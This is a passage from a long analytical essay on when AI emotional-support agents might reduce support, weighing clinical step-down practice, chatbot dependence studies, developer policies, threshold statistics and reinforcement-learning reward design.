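Blended treatment was clearly shorter. The differences in recovery and deterioration could both be chance, since 13.5% of 37 patients is only five people. The higher deterioration rate still deserves attention. At a handover, a second clinician assesses the patient afresh, but with a single therapist this doesn't happen unless a supervisor asks for it.

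The comparison probably exaggerates the time saved. Everyone in the usual-care group had stepped up, which mostly happens when low-intensity treatment has failed, whereas the blended group may have included people who would have recovered on low-intensity treatment alone. So Thew and colleagues also compared the blended group with everyone who had started on one-to-one low-intensity treatment, whether or not they later stepped up. Blended patients had more sessions than this second group (11.3 against 8.3) over a similar number of days. They dropped out about half as often (22.9% against 43.6%), though this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used more matches per patient.

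Avoiding a handover seems to spare the patient mostly waiting and repetition. The patient doesn't have to join another queue, tell a new person the whole story or spend several sessions getting used to them. An agent already has this advantage. It can also reverse a reduction in support at once, which is the safeguard that stepping up provides in a clinic.

Thew and colleagues reported outcomes for whole courses of treatment, so their evaluation doesn't show whether patients did well when their therapist reduced the intensity. In a survey, the therapists and supervisors suggested that stopping may be harder when the therapist feels able to offer more. An agent may have the same difficulty, because it can always offer more. The therapists and supervisors also wondered whether some patients need time to consolidate between intensities. A provider who adjusts a little every week may never leave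 a gap long enough to find out how the person manages alone.

### What remains when therapists are not scarce

When a therapist discharges the teacher, someone on the waiting list gets her place. That can justify ending treatment even if the teacher would have gained a little from a few more weeks. An agent doesn't have this reason to stop talking to the cook, because nobody else would get an evening conversation as a result.

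Computing costs money, so a company that charges a flat monthly price may want its heaviest users to talk to the agent less. That would save the company money, and the company shouldn't present it as care for the user.

The principle of least burden still partly applies, because it also covers the patient's own time and money. An hour's conversation every evening is 365 hours a year, more than twenty times the staff time in a long course of therapy. Whether that is a burden depends on what else the user would like to do with those hours. For the cook, who has nothing planned, it may not be one.

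An agent therefore needs a reason to reduce support that concerns the person it is talking to, whereas a clinic can weigh one patient's small loss against another's larger gain. Three possible reasons remain: continued support might make her dependent, take the place of other people in her life, or leave her out of practice at coping alone.

### Dependence and ordinary reliance

A person can get worse without something even though using it does them no harm. Someone with type 1 diabetes becomes ill without insulin, for example, but that is not a reason to taper it. Ordinary reliance can be frequent, important and hard to replace, as when a widower phones his brother every night.

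In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured emotional dependence and problematic use, which come closer to the worry. They defined emotional dependence as distress at being separated from the chatbot together with a feeling of needing it, which in severe cases resembles addiction. Problematic use is excessive, compulsive use that damages the person's health or social life. Only the second definition includes harm, so a lonely person could score fairly high on emotional dependence while benefiting from the chatbot.

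The cook would probably report that she needs her evening conversations and would miss them badly. To find out whether this is a problem, an agent would still have to ask whether she has tried to cut down and failed, whether she stays up too late, and whether she has turned down a dinner to be at home with it, because the number of messages she sends wouldn't show any of this.

Julian De Freitas, who studies AI companions at Harvard Business School, says in Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient by giving them a sense of security. He warns that it also exposes users to the company's later decisions, including changing or withdrawing the product.

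OpenAI's test is broader. Since October 2025 it has trained ChatGPT to recognise when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support and to respond by encouraging contact with other people and professionals, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. The cook would meet that description on her first lonely evening. Suggesting that she ring an old colleague does little harm, but using the same test to decide when to reduce support would take it away from the people with the fewest alternatives.

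### Heavy use and loneliness

The usual evidence for dependence comes from an experiment by Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They paid participants $100 for completing the study.

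At the end of the month, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it, showed more problematic use, and socialised less with other people. These associations held after the researchers adjusted for each participant's starting levels.

These findings don't show that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to stay beyond the five minutes. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week will be lonelier by the fourth and may well talk to ChatGPT for longer in between. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day doesn't account for a breakup that happened later. The study's two preregistered questions, listed in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were about voice and topic, not the amount of use.

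The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell very slightly on average, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Most participants were in a very different situation from the cook. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. After a week, their mean dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. More than 70% had never used a companion chatbot. A study of people paid to chat provides little evidence about those who seek out an agent every night because they have nobody else.

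The random assignments give better evidence about what kind of support to offer. For the same time spent, people assigned the engaging voice were less dependent than people assigned text. People assigned the neutral voice were also less dependent than the text group, but the difference was smaller. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose any topic. These results don't suggest that warmth or personal conversation makes people dependent.

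The engaging voice kept people talking longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, so comparing voice and text "for the same time spent" leaves out any harm from the extra minutes. The advantages of voice also faded among heavier users, and heavier use was associated with a steeper drop in time spent with other people for the neutral voice than for text.

Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence than conversation on freely chosen topics. An agent that watched for dependence only when people talked about their feelings could miss someone who can no longer plan a meal or answer a message without the agent's help.

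In studies of Ash, by contrast, more use went with better outcomes. Among users who were getting better, Hull and colleagues found that those who engaged more had larger falls in PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning*, surveyed people with long-term physical conditions who had signed up for Ash six months earlier. Of the 169 who had kept using it, 61.4% said their mental health had improved, compared with 34.3% of the 73 who had barely used it or never started.

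That gap doesn't establish cause either. People tend to abandon an app that isn't helping, so those who remain will look healthier. Only 4.5% of the active users and 0.7% of the non-users whom the researchers emailed completed the survey, and most of the researchers worked for Ash's maker. Heavy use goes with worse outcomes in one setting and better outcomes in another, and neither pattern shows what would happen to a particular user if her agent reduced support. To learn that, researchers would have to randomly assign the amount of support.

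### Other people, and coping alone

Testing for displacement requires a comparison with people who have no chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to chat with Replika, the companion app, or play word games for three weeks. They found no significant effect overall on participants' social health and relationships.

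This result counts against the idea that talking to a chatbot steadily replaces other people in an ordinary person's life, though three weeks is short and these participants had not sought a companion. Ash users reported less loneliness and more social interaction after ten weeks, but the study by Hull and colleagues had no comparison group. In the HealthDay survey of young Americans, those who had recently used chatbots for their mental health were more likely than others to have talked to friends and family.

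The worry that an agent displaces human contact may be justified for some people even if it isn't on average. If a student used to ring her father after a bad day and now opens an app, both of them have lost something. The cook has nobody to ring, so her agent isn't taking anyone's place. An agent would need to know whether a person has any human contact it could displace before treating displacement as a reason to reduce support.

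Even then, encouraging the contact may work better than withdrawing the agent. Hull and colleagues had a language model classify what Ash did in short stretches of conversation. Ash validated the user's feelings in 97.1% of these stretches and encouraged the user to turn to other people for support in 7.8%. Users with more severe depression received this encouragement more often, although Ash had no access to their questionnaire scores.

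The third reason has the least evidence. If an agent calms a man within a minute every time he panics, he may never discover that the panic would have passed on its own. Therapists who treat anxiety are wary of constant reassurance for much the same reason. This reason also fits NHS England's aim that, before discharge, patients have learned something they can use next time.

None of these studies measured how well people cope when the chatbot isn't there. At six weeks, Ash users said they remembered particular things the chatbot had told them and thought of it when they were distressed. Researchers see the same thing in patients who have absorbed something from a therapist, but thinking of the chatbot could equally be the first step towards opening the app.

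If the concern is lost practice, the agent should change the kind of help it gives, as the nurse's agent did, but it doesn't need to restrict when she can write. If the agent is crowding out other people, it makes sense to cut its unprompted evening messages. Compulsive use might call for limits on conversation length or late-night access, agreed with the user. None of these three reasons supports reducing every part of support at once, as a clinic does when it reduces sessions.

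### Trials in which chatbots helped

A developer also has to consider what the user would lose if support were reduced. Therabot, from Dartmouth College, was the first chatbot trained on clinically relevant data to be tested in a randomised trial, and Hull and colleagues call the results promising. Symptoms fell further among people who used it than among those on a waiting list. This is evidence for starting support, but the trial can't show when to stop because it didn't compare people who continued with people who tapered.

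The Ash pilot followed people for longer. Its 299 American adults all scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 at the start, and their average PHQ-9 score was 15.5. After ten weeks, their depression scores had fallen by a standardised difference of 0.93, or about 4.6 points if calculated from the spread of scores at the start. That would leave the average user near 11, just above the clinical cut-off. Hull and colleagues classed 57.2% of users as non-responders.

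The pilot is relevant to tapering because people used Ash less over time. They averaged 3.2 sessions a week during the first six weeks, but this dropped to about 0.5 over the following months and stayed there. In the second half of the year, the median user sent no messages and only 35% used Ash at all. Most users had tapered on their own, without a rule, yet the average improvement at twelve months was as large as at ten weeks.

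Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because the researchers selected people with high scores, and they had no control group to measure how much. They left out anyone who never returned a follow-up questionnaire, though analyses of later missing scores found no significant differences. They had also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe addiction. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash.

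The bigger difficulty for a step-down rule is that the users in the pilot chose when to cut back. Someone who stops opening an app because she is busy and feels fine is in a different position from someone whose agent has decided she should use it less. The pilot suggests that many people will reduce their own use if nothing prompts them to return, so a developer's main job may be to avoid such prompts. The hard cases are the people who still want to talk every day after six months, and an average over all users gives little guidance on them.

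By the sixth week, about a third of users said they had fully achieved the goals they had set at the start. Achieving those goals might be a better occasion than a PHQ-9 score of 9 for an agent to bring up reducing support, because the goals reflect what the person came for.

### What developers ask of their models

In October 2025, OpenAI added the first section on emotional reliance to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who said the section aimed to keep people connected to the wider world and to avoid encouraging isolation or reliance on the assistant. He described the section as root-level, and OpenAI (2025) defines root rules as ones that neither developers nor users can override, so a company that built a companion on OpenAI's models was not supposed to be able to switch this rule off.

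The same month, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. The company wants ChatGPT to give people a supportive space and guide them to friends, family or a professional when appropriate. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that another language model checks whether ChatGPT's replies break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. This test can catch a reply that tells a user she needs nobody else, but it can't show whether she has become dependent over six months of replies that each passed.

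OpenAI has since added to these rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to working for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time in the product that doesn't benefit them. An August update, recorded in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers.

The October 2026 revision rebuilt the Spec around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This value fits an agent that prompts the nurse to write her own message, and fits less well with one that quietly becomes harder to reach because it has concluded that she would be better off.

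*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own and risks paternalism. The model may point out things the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has made. By that standard, an agent could ask the cook whether her evenings are going the way she wants, but it couldn't cut them short based on a forecast.

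Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Anthropic accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. The cook might well endorse her evenings, but the student who no longer rings her father might not endorse her reliance. When someone leans on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

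Neither company sets a score, a length of time or an amount of use at which its models should reduce support. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes, so a user may get more or less support than the policy calls for.

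## How a step-down rule for an agent could be written

Neither NHS England nor the AI companies provide a score for stepping down support, so a developer who wants a step-down rule will have to write one. A vague criterion can work for a therapist, who knows the patient and can take a doubtful case to her supervisor. But an agent with a million users would apply its own interpretation to all of them, and that interpretation might change with the next update.

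### The parts of a rule

The developer has to decide which measures to use, what threshold they must cross, how many readings must cross it, the minimum time a user stays at each level, how large each reduction is, how to monitor the user afterwards, what triggers a return to more support, and whom to exclude. If the rule set no minimum time at each level, a few good weeks could take the retired cook from nightly conversations to none. The rule also needs a trigger for restoring support, because otherwise it would gradually discharge users with no way to reverse a reduction.

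Asthma doctors also treat people in steps, and their guidance covers reducing treatment in much more detail. The Global Initiative for Asthma (GINA, 2025) advises doctors to consider stepping treatment down after three months or more of good asthma control, though another page of the same guide gives two to three months. *GINA 2026* (Galloway, 2026) summarises the updated strategy (GINA, 2026), which also calls for stable lung function over at least three months. It describes cutting the dose of inhaled steroid by 25% to 50% as safe for most patients.

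| Part of the rule | NHS Talking Therapies | Asthma guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | PHQ-9, GAD-7 or a measure for the disorder, WSAS | Symptoms, lung function, risk factors for attacks |
| Threshold for stepping down | No score | Good symptom control and stable lung function |
| Readings and minimum time | Not set | At least three months |
| Size of each reduction | Not set | 25% to 50% of the steroid dose |
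| Monitoring afterwards | Scores at every session while treatment lasts | Symptoms or peak flow, and a follow-up appointment |
| Restoring treatment | No trigger specific to people who stepped down | A written action plan, and enough medication to resume the old dose |
| Reasons to hold back | Continuing disability, unfinished relapse prevention | Recent attacks and other risk factors |

Several of the asthma conditions make a reduction easy to reverse. The patient already has the medication at home and a written plan for using it, so she doesn't have to wait for an appointment when her breathing gets worse. An agent could likewise restore its previous level of support on the evening the user asks, without assessing her first.

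Asthma doctors also assess risk separately from symptoms, because people with few symptoms can still have severe attacks. *Expert opinion on gray areas in asthma management*, by a group of Italian specialists, advises leaving treatment unchanged for anyone who had two or more attacks in the past year, however well that person feels now. It also suggests checking whether pollen season or winter viruses are approaching before reducing treatment. For an agent, the equivalents would be a history of repeated depression and a predictable hard time, such as the anniversary of a death, neither of which would show up in a PHQ-9 score.

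The order of reductions matters when treatment has several parts. In *Is It Safe to Reduce Inhaled Corticosteroid Dose in Severe Asthma Patients*, a study of people on newer antibody drugs, doctors stopped the add-on medicines first, then lowered the steroid dose from high to medium to low, but no lower. They checked patients every month. Only 21 people stepped down, so the study is more useful as an example of a clear protocol than as evidence of safety. An agent could follow a similar order by first cutting its unprompted messages, then doing less of the user's work for her, and limiting her ability to reach it last, if at all.

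Doctors can reduce treatment to find out whether a patient needs it. If a patient takes inhaled steroids but has normal lung tests, the asthma diagnosis may be wrong, and GINA suggests considering a lower dose. If symptoms return and lung function falls, the patient has asthma and goes back to the lowest dose that worked. If nothing changes even at the lowest dose, the doctor may stop treatment and watch the patient closely for at least a year. A small, reversible reduction could also show whether the plumber and the cook, who both score 7 for different reasons, need support.

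Asthma doctors have a physical measurement to go by, unlike anyone using the PHQ-9. According to *A qualitative interview study to investigate opportunities for improvement*, one of the main research questions in the 2024 UK asthma guideline is still when to step down safely. The three-month period is a sensible convention, but it may not suit depression.

### How many low scores to require

Suppose a user's true PHQ-9 level stays at 11, like the earlier patient's, so about 25% of her scores are 9 or less. She fills in the questionnaire every week for eight weeks. If an agent reduces her support because of the scores of 9 or less, it has made a mistake.

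If one score below 10 is enough to reduce support, the agent avoids the mistake only when all eight scores are 10 or more. The chance of that is 0.75⁸, or about 10%, so the agent wrongly reduces support about 90% of the time.

For two low scores in a row, let N(n) be the chance of getting through n weeks without such a pair, and let p be the chance of one low score. There are two ways to get through. Either this week's score is high and there was no pair before it, or this week's score is low, last week's was high and there was no pair before that:

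N(n) = (1 − p) × N(n − 1) + p(1 − p) × N(n − 2)

N(0) and N(1) are both 1 because a pair can't occur in less than two weeks. With p at 0.248, its value before rounding, N(8) is 0.69, so the chance of a wrong step-down is 31%. If the rule requires three in a row, a similar formula gives a 7% chance.

The table also shows the chance of the same mistake over a year and how long a user who is well would wait. That user is the nurse, whose true level is 7, and about 87% of her scores are below 10.

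| Scores below 10 required | Wrong step-down in 8 weeks (true level 11) | Wrong step-down in a year (true level 11) | Average wait (true level 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | Almost 100% | 1.1 weeks |
| Two in a row | 31% | 93% | 2.5 weeks |
| Three in a row | 7% | 45% | 4.0 weeks |

Requiring three low scores before reducing support looks safe over eight weeks, about the length of a typical NHS course, but much less so over a year. An agent has no last session, so the longer it keeps checking scores, the more likely it is that the rule will be met by chance.

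These figures assume that errors are independent from week to week. But each PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, so weekly readings overlap. This makes runs of low scores more likely, and 31% and 7% are probably too low. Taking readings two weeks apart removes the overlap. The chance of three low scores in a row within eight weeks then falls to about 3%, because there are only four readings, and the nurse's average wait doubles to about eight weeks.

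Waiting to reduce support does the nurse little harm. She keeps getting help she could do without, which takes some of her time and may delay her practice at managing alone. Because an agent has no waiting list to consider, it can use a much more cautious rule than a clinic can.

A lower threshold would make the rule more cautious. If the agent required three weekly scores in a row of 7 or less, the user at 11 would have less than a 1% chance of a wrong step-down in a year. Someone at 4 would wait a little over three weeks on average, and the nurse a little over nine. Someone settled at 9 would wait about 20 months, which may be reasonable, since people who finished treatment with residual symptoms relapsed much more often in the West Yorkshire study.

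### When to restore support

If an agent reduced support at scores below 10 and restored it at 10 or above, it would have about a two-in-three chance of restoring the nurse's support within eight weeks, even though nothing about her had changed. Her support would keep going up and down with measurement error. Engineers solve the same problem in heating thermostats by making them switch on at a slightly lower temperature than they switch off, a gap called hysteresis.

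Suppose support returns only at a score of 13 or more. The nurse's score would have to rise 6 points, the programme's standard for reliable change, and this would happen by chance about 5% of the time over eight weeks. The cook, whose level would rise to 14 with less support, would score 13 or more on about three readings in four. Her support could still return late, because her first score after a sudden drop in mood would include good days from before the drop.

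A fixed cut-off of 13 would miss someone who starts reducing support at a score of 3 and rises to 9, even though that person has got reliably worse. So the rule should also restore support after a 6-point rise from the score at which the reduction began. One such reading should be enough, although reducing support took three, because restoring it needlessly adds only a few conversations. The agent should also ask directly whether the change has made things harder, since many people in the ANTLER trial felt worse after stopping antidepressants while average scores stayed low.

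The user's own behaviour is another signal. Doctors ask asthma patients with a combined inhaler how often they needed it over the past four weeks. An agent that has stopped sending the first message could similarly count how often the user starts a conversation. More conversations could mean that the user is struggling, though they might also have more to talk about.

A rule for unprompted messages alone might work as follows. The agent collects the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 every fortnight and the WSAS every month. After three fortnights in a row with a PHQ-9 of 7 or less, a GAD-7 below 8 and little disability, it proposes sending half as many messages and changes nothing else. It waits three months before proposing another cut. It returns to the old level if the user asks, if her PHQ-9 reaches 13 or rises by 6 points, or if her GAD-7 rises by 4. A missing score pauses the process. The rule excludes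 anyone with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or bipolar disorder, and anyone going through a bereavement or similar upheaval. The numbers are illustrative and untested. With these numbers, the nurse would wait at least four months, on average, for her first reduction.

### Letting outcomes set the intensity

A developer could instead let software learn from results how much support to give. John Piette and colleagues at the University of Michigan did this for chronic back pain, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns to favour those that bring higher rewards.

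The trial included 278 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, with an average age of 64. All were offered ten weeks of CBT for pain. The comparison group had a 45-minute phone session with a therapist each week. Patients in the other group reported their step counts, sleep, pain and mood in short automated calls every day. Each week, the software recommended a 45-minute session, a 15-minute session, or a recorded message in which the therapist commented on the patient's reports.

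According to the abstract of the 2022 results, reproduced by Neuroscience News, the main measure was a 24-point scale of disability from back pain. At three months, the adjustable-treatment group scored 0.72 points better than the full-therapy group (95% confidence interval from 2.06 better to 0.62 worse), which was enough to show that it did no worse. At six months, 37% of the adjustable-treatment group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of the full-therapy group. The groups did not differ significantly on secondary measures. Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good as standard* (2022) reports that adjustable treatment used 30% of the therapist time that weekly 45-minute sessions would have taken, and that 82% of patients in that group completed all their weekly sessions, compared with 57% in the full-therapy group.

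This is the best evidence so far that software can reduce therapist time without making patients worse off on average, but it doesn't show that the learning was responsible. A patient who dislikes long phone calls may simply stay longer in a programme that offers short ones. Separating the two explanations would have required a third group that received the same mix of sessions in a fixed or random order.

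A later trial suggests that the recorded messages may explain much of the benefit. ReachMD's *Self-Directed CBT-CP Outperformed Clinician-Delivered CBT in VHA Trial* (2026) covers 764 veterans with chronic pain, half of whom worked through an 11-week programme on their own with weekly recorded feedback from a coach. No algorithm adjusted how much help they got. After four months, pain interfered with their lives less than for patients treated by a clinician (5.26 against 6.23 on a 10-point scale), and the difference lasted a year. About a quarter of participants had no outcome data at four months. The trial didn't repeat Piette's test of the software, but it shows that the least intensive option can work well for people who never had more intensive support.

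An agent could also borrow some safeguards from the trial's protocol. In *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016) planned to exclude people who were suicidal or scored 20 or more on the PHQ-9. If a patient missed more than half of the daily calls in a two-week period, a member of staff would ring to find out why. An expert panel could also override the software. For example, it could set a fixed rule for restoring support, so that if a patient's activity fell by more than 20% for two weeks running, the next two sessions would be full-length, whatever the software had learned.

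*Automated Messaging Delivered Alongside Behavioral Treatment for Weight Loss* describes a similar system in a trial called Project ReLearn. After a month of weekly groups, an AI chooses each week for eleven months among a small video group, a 12-minute individual call and an automated message. Like Piette's software, it decides how much human contact to give, and its lightest option is an automated message. A support agent already provides that lightest level of support, so these systems can't show what happens when the automated support itself is reduced.

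### What the reward teaches

*Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain* (Gajane, Newman and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward used with Piette's data. Up to 0.5 came from the change in the patient's step count and up to 0.5 from two questions about how far pain interfered with life. The reward was then reduced by 0.02 for a 15-minute session and 0.06 for a 45-minute one.

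Suppose the algorithm, LinUCB, predicts outcomes of 0.60 for a patient who gets a recorded message, 0.63 with a short session and 0.65 with a long one. After the deductions for therapist time, these become 0.60, 0.61 and 0.59, so it recommends the short session, although the long one would help the patient slightly more. The designers set the deductions by deciding how much improvement an hour of a therapist's time was worth. LinUCB also gives some preference to options whose outcomes are still uncertain, so that it keeps learning.

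This software has an advantage over a PHQ-9 threshold, which depends on how well someone is. The software compares what would happen under each level of support, which is needed to tell the nurse from the cook. But it would treat a patient who is doing badly, and whom no option seems to help, much like someone who has recovered. She would also get the recorded message, because therapist time would add nothing to her predicted score.

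An agent's time costs very little, so a deduction for each conversation would need some other justification. If a developer worried about dependence rewarded low use directly, for example by making each week's reward minus the number of minutes spent talking, a week of silence would earn the most. The plumber might go silent because he has got on with his life, but another user might do so because they found the replies useless or were too depressed to type.

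The software could not distinguish between them, and it would drift towards whatever made people leave. Dull or unhelpful replies would drive people away faster than helping them recover would. Adding symptom scores to the reward would only partly solve the problem, because people who leave also stop sending scores. If the developer left missing weeks out of the average, driving away a user who would have scored 18 would improve it.

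Gajane and colleagues describe a related mistake in commercial healthcare software, which used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were and risked worsening racial disparities. Low spending on a patient can mean that the patient is well or that they can't get care, and low use of an agent is just as ambiguous.

Software of this kind also credits each recommendation only with the result that follows it, in this case within about a week. A conversation that teaches the nurse something that keeps her well next spring gets no extra credit for that. Because relapse often takes months, an agent that reduced support on Monday and detected no change by Sunday would learn that the reduction did no harm. To account for later relapses, it would need rewards that covered at least six months, and therefore far more data.

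Gajane and colleagues also found that recommendations could serve women and men differently, depending on which facts about the patient the software used. Women made up only about a tenth of the trial, so the software had little data on what worked for them. The same would be true of any small group of users whose needs differ from the majority's.

### Thresholds and predictions

A developer could also keep a fixed rule but base it on a prediction instead of the current score. Hentati Isacsson, Zantvoort and colleagues (2024) report in *Making the most out of timeseries symptom data* that the strongest predictor of how someone will do in internet-based CBT is their repeated symptom scores during treatment. In *Deep learning for the prediction of clinical outcomes in internet-delivered CBT*, Prasad, Chien and colleagues (2023) used such scores and records of programme use from 45,876 clients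 of a digital provider to predict outcomes. A model that uses repeated scores could distinguish two users who both score 9 this week, one of whom has come down steadily from 20 while the other has swung between 5 and 15.

These models, though, predict how people do during treatment. A prediction that the cook will score 7 next month may be accurate if her conversations continue. To predict her score without them, a model would have to be trained on data from people whose support was reduced, preferably at random.

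Services mainly use such predictions to find people who are doing badly. The software compares a patient's scores with the course expected for similar people and alerts the therapist when the patient falls behind. *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* says there is growing evidence that such feedback and prediction tools improve treatment. But its researchers knew of only one randomised trial in internet-based treatment, which was for insomnia, and of none in any setting where therapists, patients and assessors were all unaware of who had the tool. They trained their own model on data from more than 6,000 past patients. According to Piette and colleagues, the advice clinicians received on changing treatment after such feedback typically lacked evidence.

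A simpler form of alert uses a fixed percentage. In a German trial described in *Cost-effectiveness of guideline-based stepped and collaborative care versus treatment as usual*, doctors were to consider more intensive treatment if depression hadn't improved by at least 20% since the last contact. For someone at 15 on the PHQ-9, that is 3 points, roughly the standard error of the difference between two scores, so a patient who hadn't changed would appear to have improved enough about one time in five. For an agent, either kind of alert would work better as a trigger for restoring support than for reducing it, because it identifies people who are doing worse than expected and doesn't show who could manage with less.

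*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) tested prediction at the start of treatment in four of the English services. The trial randomly assigned 30 clinicians either to follow normal stepped care or to use a program that drew on symptoms, disability, personality traits, employment and ethnicity to predict each patient's chance of recovery. The program recommended high-intensity therapy for patients with a poor outlook and low-intensity treatment for most others, and the patient and clinician made the final choice together.

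Among patients who started with a PHQ-9 of 10 or more, 52.3% of those in the program's group finished below 10 with a fall of at least 6 points, compared with 45.1% under stepped care. The extra cost was about £105 per patient. The program sent 49% of its group straight to high-intensity therapy, compared with 21% under stepped care, so its patients may have done better because more of them got more treatment, rather than because of its predictions. The patients with a poor outlook, whom the program was supposed to help most, did not improve significantly more than similar patients under stepped care (39.4% against 33.8%). Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge both points. They measured outcomes at the last session, so the trial can't show whether the gains lasted.

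*Adaptive vs Monthly Support for Weight-Loss Maintenance* (Ross, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) more directly compared support triggered by predicted risk with support on a fixed schedule. The trial included 255 people who had lost at least 5% of their weight in a 16-week programme. For the next 20 months, half got phone support once a month, and half got it when an algorithm estimated a high risk of regain. The monthly group regained 1.75 kg and the algorithm group 1.27 kg, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 60% of each group maintained a loss of at least 5%.

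The algorithm did no better than a monthly phone call, even though weight is easier to measure than mood. A better algorithm might outperform the call, but for now a developer has little reason to replace a simple threshold with a prediction that users would find harder to understand or dispute.

### Trials that would test a rule

The most direct test would enroll willing users who met the rule's conditions but still wanted to talk to the agent often. Half would taper and half would continue as before, and the researchers would compare how many in each group relapsed over the following year. Users who tapered could have their support back whenever they wanted, as under the rule itself.

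Such a trial would aim to show that tapering isn't much worse than continuing, so the researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they could accept. If 30% of users relapsed either way, the trial would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 10 percentage points, and about 1,300 to have the same chance of ruling out an increase of 5 points. That is a lot of people for a clinic to recruit, but a small share of a popular chatbot's users.

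Weight-loss researchers have run trials that begin with people who responded to treatment. In *Weight loss-induced improvement of body weight and insulin sensitivity is not amplified*, 143 people who had lost at least 8% of their weight were assigned to either 36 further counselling meetings at gradually longer intervals or none. The tapered meetings didn't add to the improvement people had already made. A trial of an agent could include a similar third group whose support stopped at once, but only the part of that support that is safe to remove, such as unprompted messages.

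It would also be useful to compare the rule with letting users decide for themselves. Most people in the Ash pilot cut down without any rule, so a rule that does no better than leaving them alone isn't worth having. The trial could also test several parts of support at once. For example, it could assign unprompted messages and conversation length independently, so that a quarter of users kept both, a quarter lost both and the rest lost one or the other. This would measure the effect of each in the same group of users.

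A trial that admits only people who pass the rule could show that tapering is safe for them without showing that the score mattered, because people who failed the rule might have tapered just as safely. To test the threshold itself, researchers would have to taper some people on either side of it, perhaps with PHQ-9 scores of 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and see whether the harm differed. Detecting such a difference takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

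The trial could also test what to do when lighter support fails. Northwestern University's *Tech Can’t Replace Human Coaches in Obesity Treatment* (2024) describes a trial in which half the participants started with technology alone and half with technology and a coach, and those who responded poorly then got more support. Researchers could adapt this design to study reducing support, randomly assigning people who got worse during a taper either to return to their old level of support or to get something extra for a while.

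For someone like the cook, an average over thousands of users may be little help. She and the agent could alternate three weeks of nightly conversations with three weeks of fewer, repeating this a few times while she recorded her mood. If she felt worse in each quieter period and better after it, that would be fairly good evidence that she needs the conversations. The method works only when the effects of support fade quickly, so it would be little use for finding out whether what the nurse has learned will last.

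Someone other than the agent should collect the scores in any of these trials. Users who taper have fewer conversations with the agent, so they would have fewer chances to answer a questionnaire if only the agent gave it. The group that most needs monitoring would then have the most missing data.

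## Users who are harmed when support is reduced

A course of therapy lasts a few months and aims to reduce symptoms, so it makes sense to reduce support once a patient's symptom scores have fallen. People talk to support agents for many other reasons, sometimes for years. For some of them, reducing support is a mistake even when a low symptom score is accurate.

The simplest rule based on the clinic's model reduces support when someone's PHQ-9 score stays below 10. The more cautious rule described earlier requires three fortnightly scores of 7 or less, starts by halving the agent's unprompted messages, and excludes people with suicidal thoughts or a recent bereavement. It avoids only some of the mistakes discussed below.

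### Six people with low scores

A librarian has had four episodes of depression, each of which began in late autumn. In September she is well and scores 4. Both rules would reduce her support because neither uses her history. Under the cautious rule, the next cut would come in December, when she is most likely to be ill. In the ANTLER trial, people with similar histories relapsed more often when they stopped antidepressants, although their scores had averaged just under 4. The rule would restore her support after a 6-point rise, but because each score covers two weeks, the agent might not react until she was three weeks into the relapse.

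The second person is a woman who looks after her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. She often thinks about suicide but has told nobody, because she is afraid of being admitted to a hospital and leaving him alone. She answers "not at all" to the PHQ-9's last item and scores 7. The cautious rule excludes people with suicidal thoughts, but it relies on that item to identify them, so her support would start to taper and she would have less contact with the one listener she might have told.

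Her fear is plausible. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. Of these, 21.3% had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional, including one who was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's. The most common reason was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%). Most respondents (71.3%) were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so even users who have a clinician may not have told them everything.

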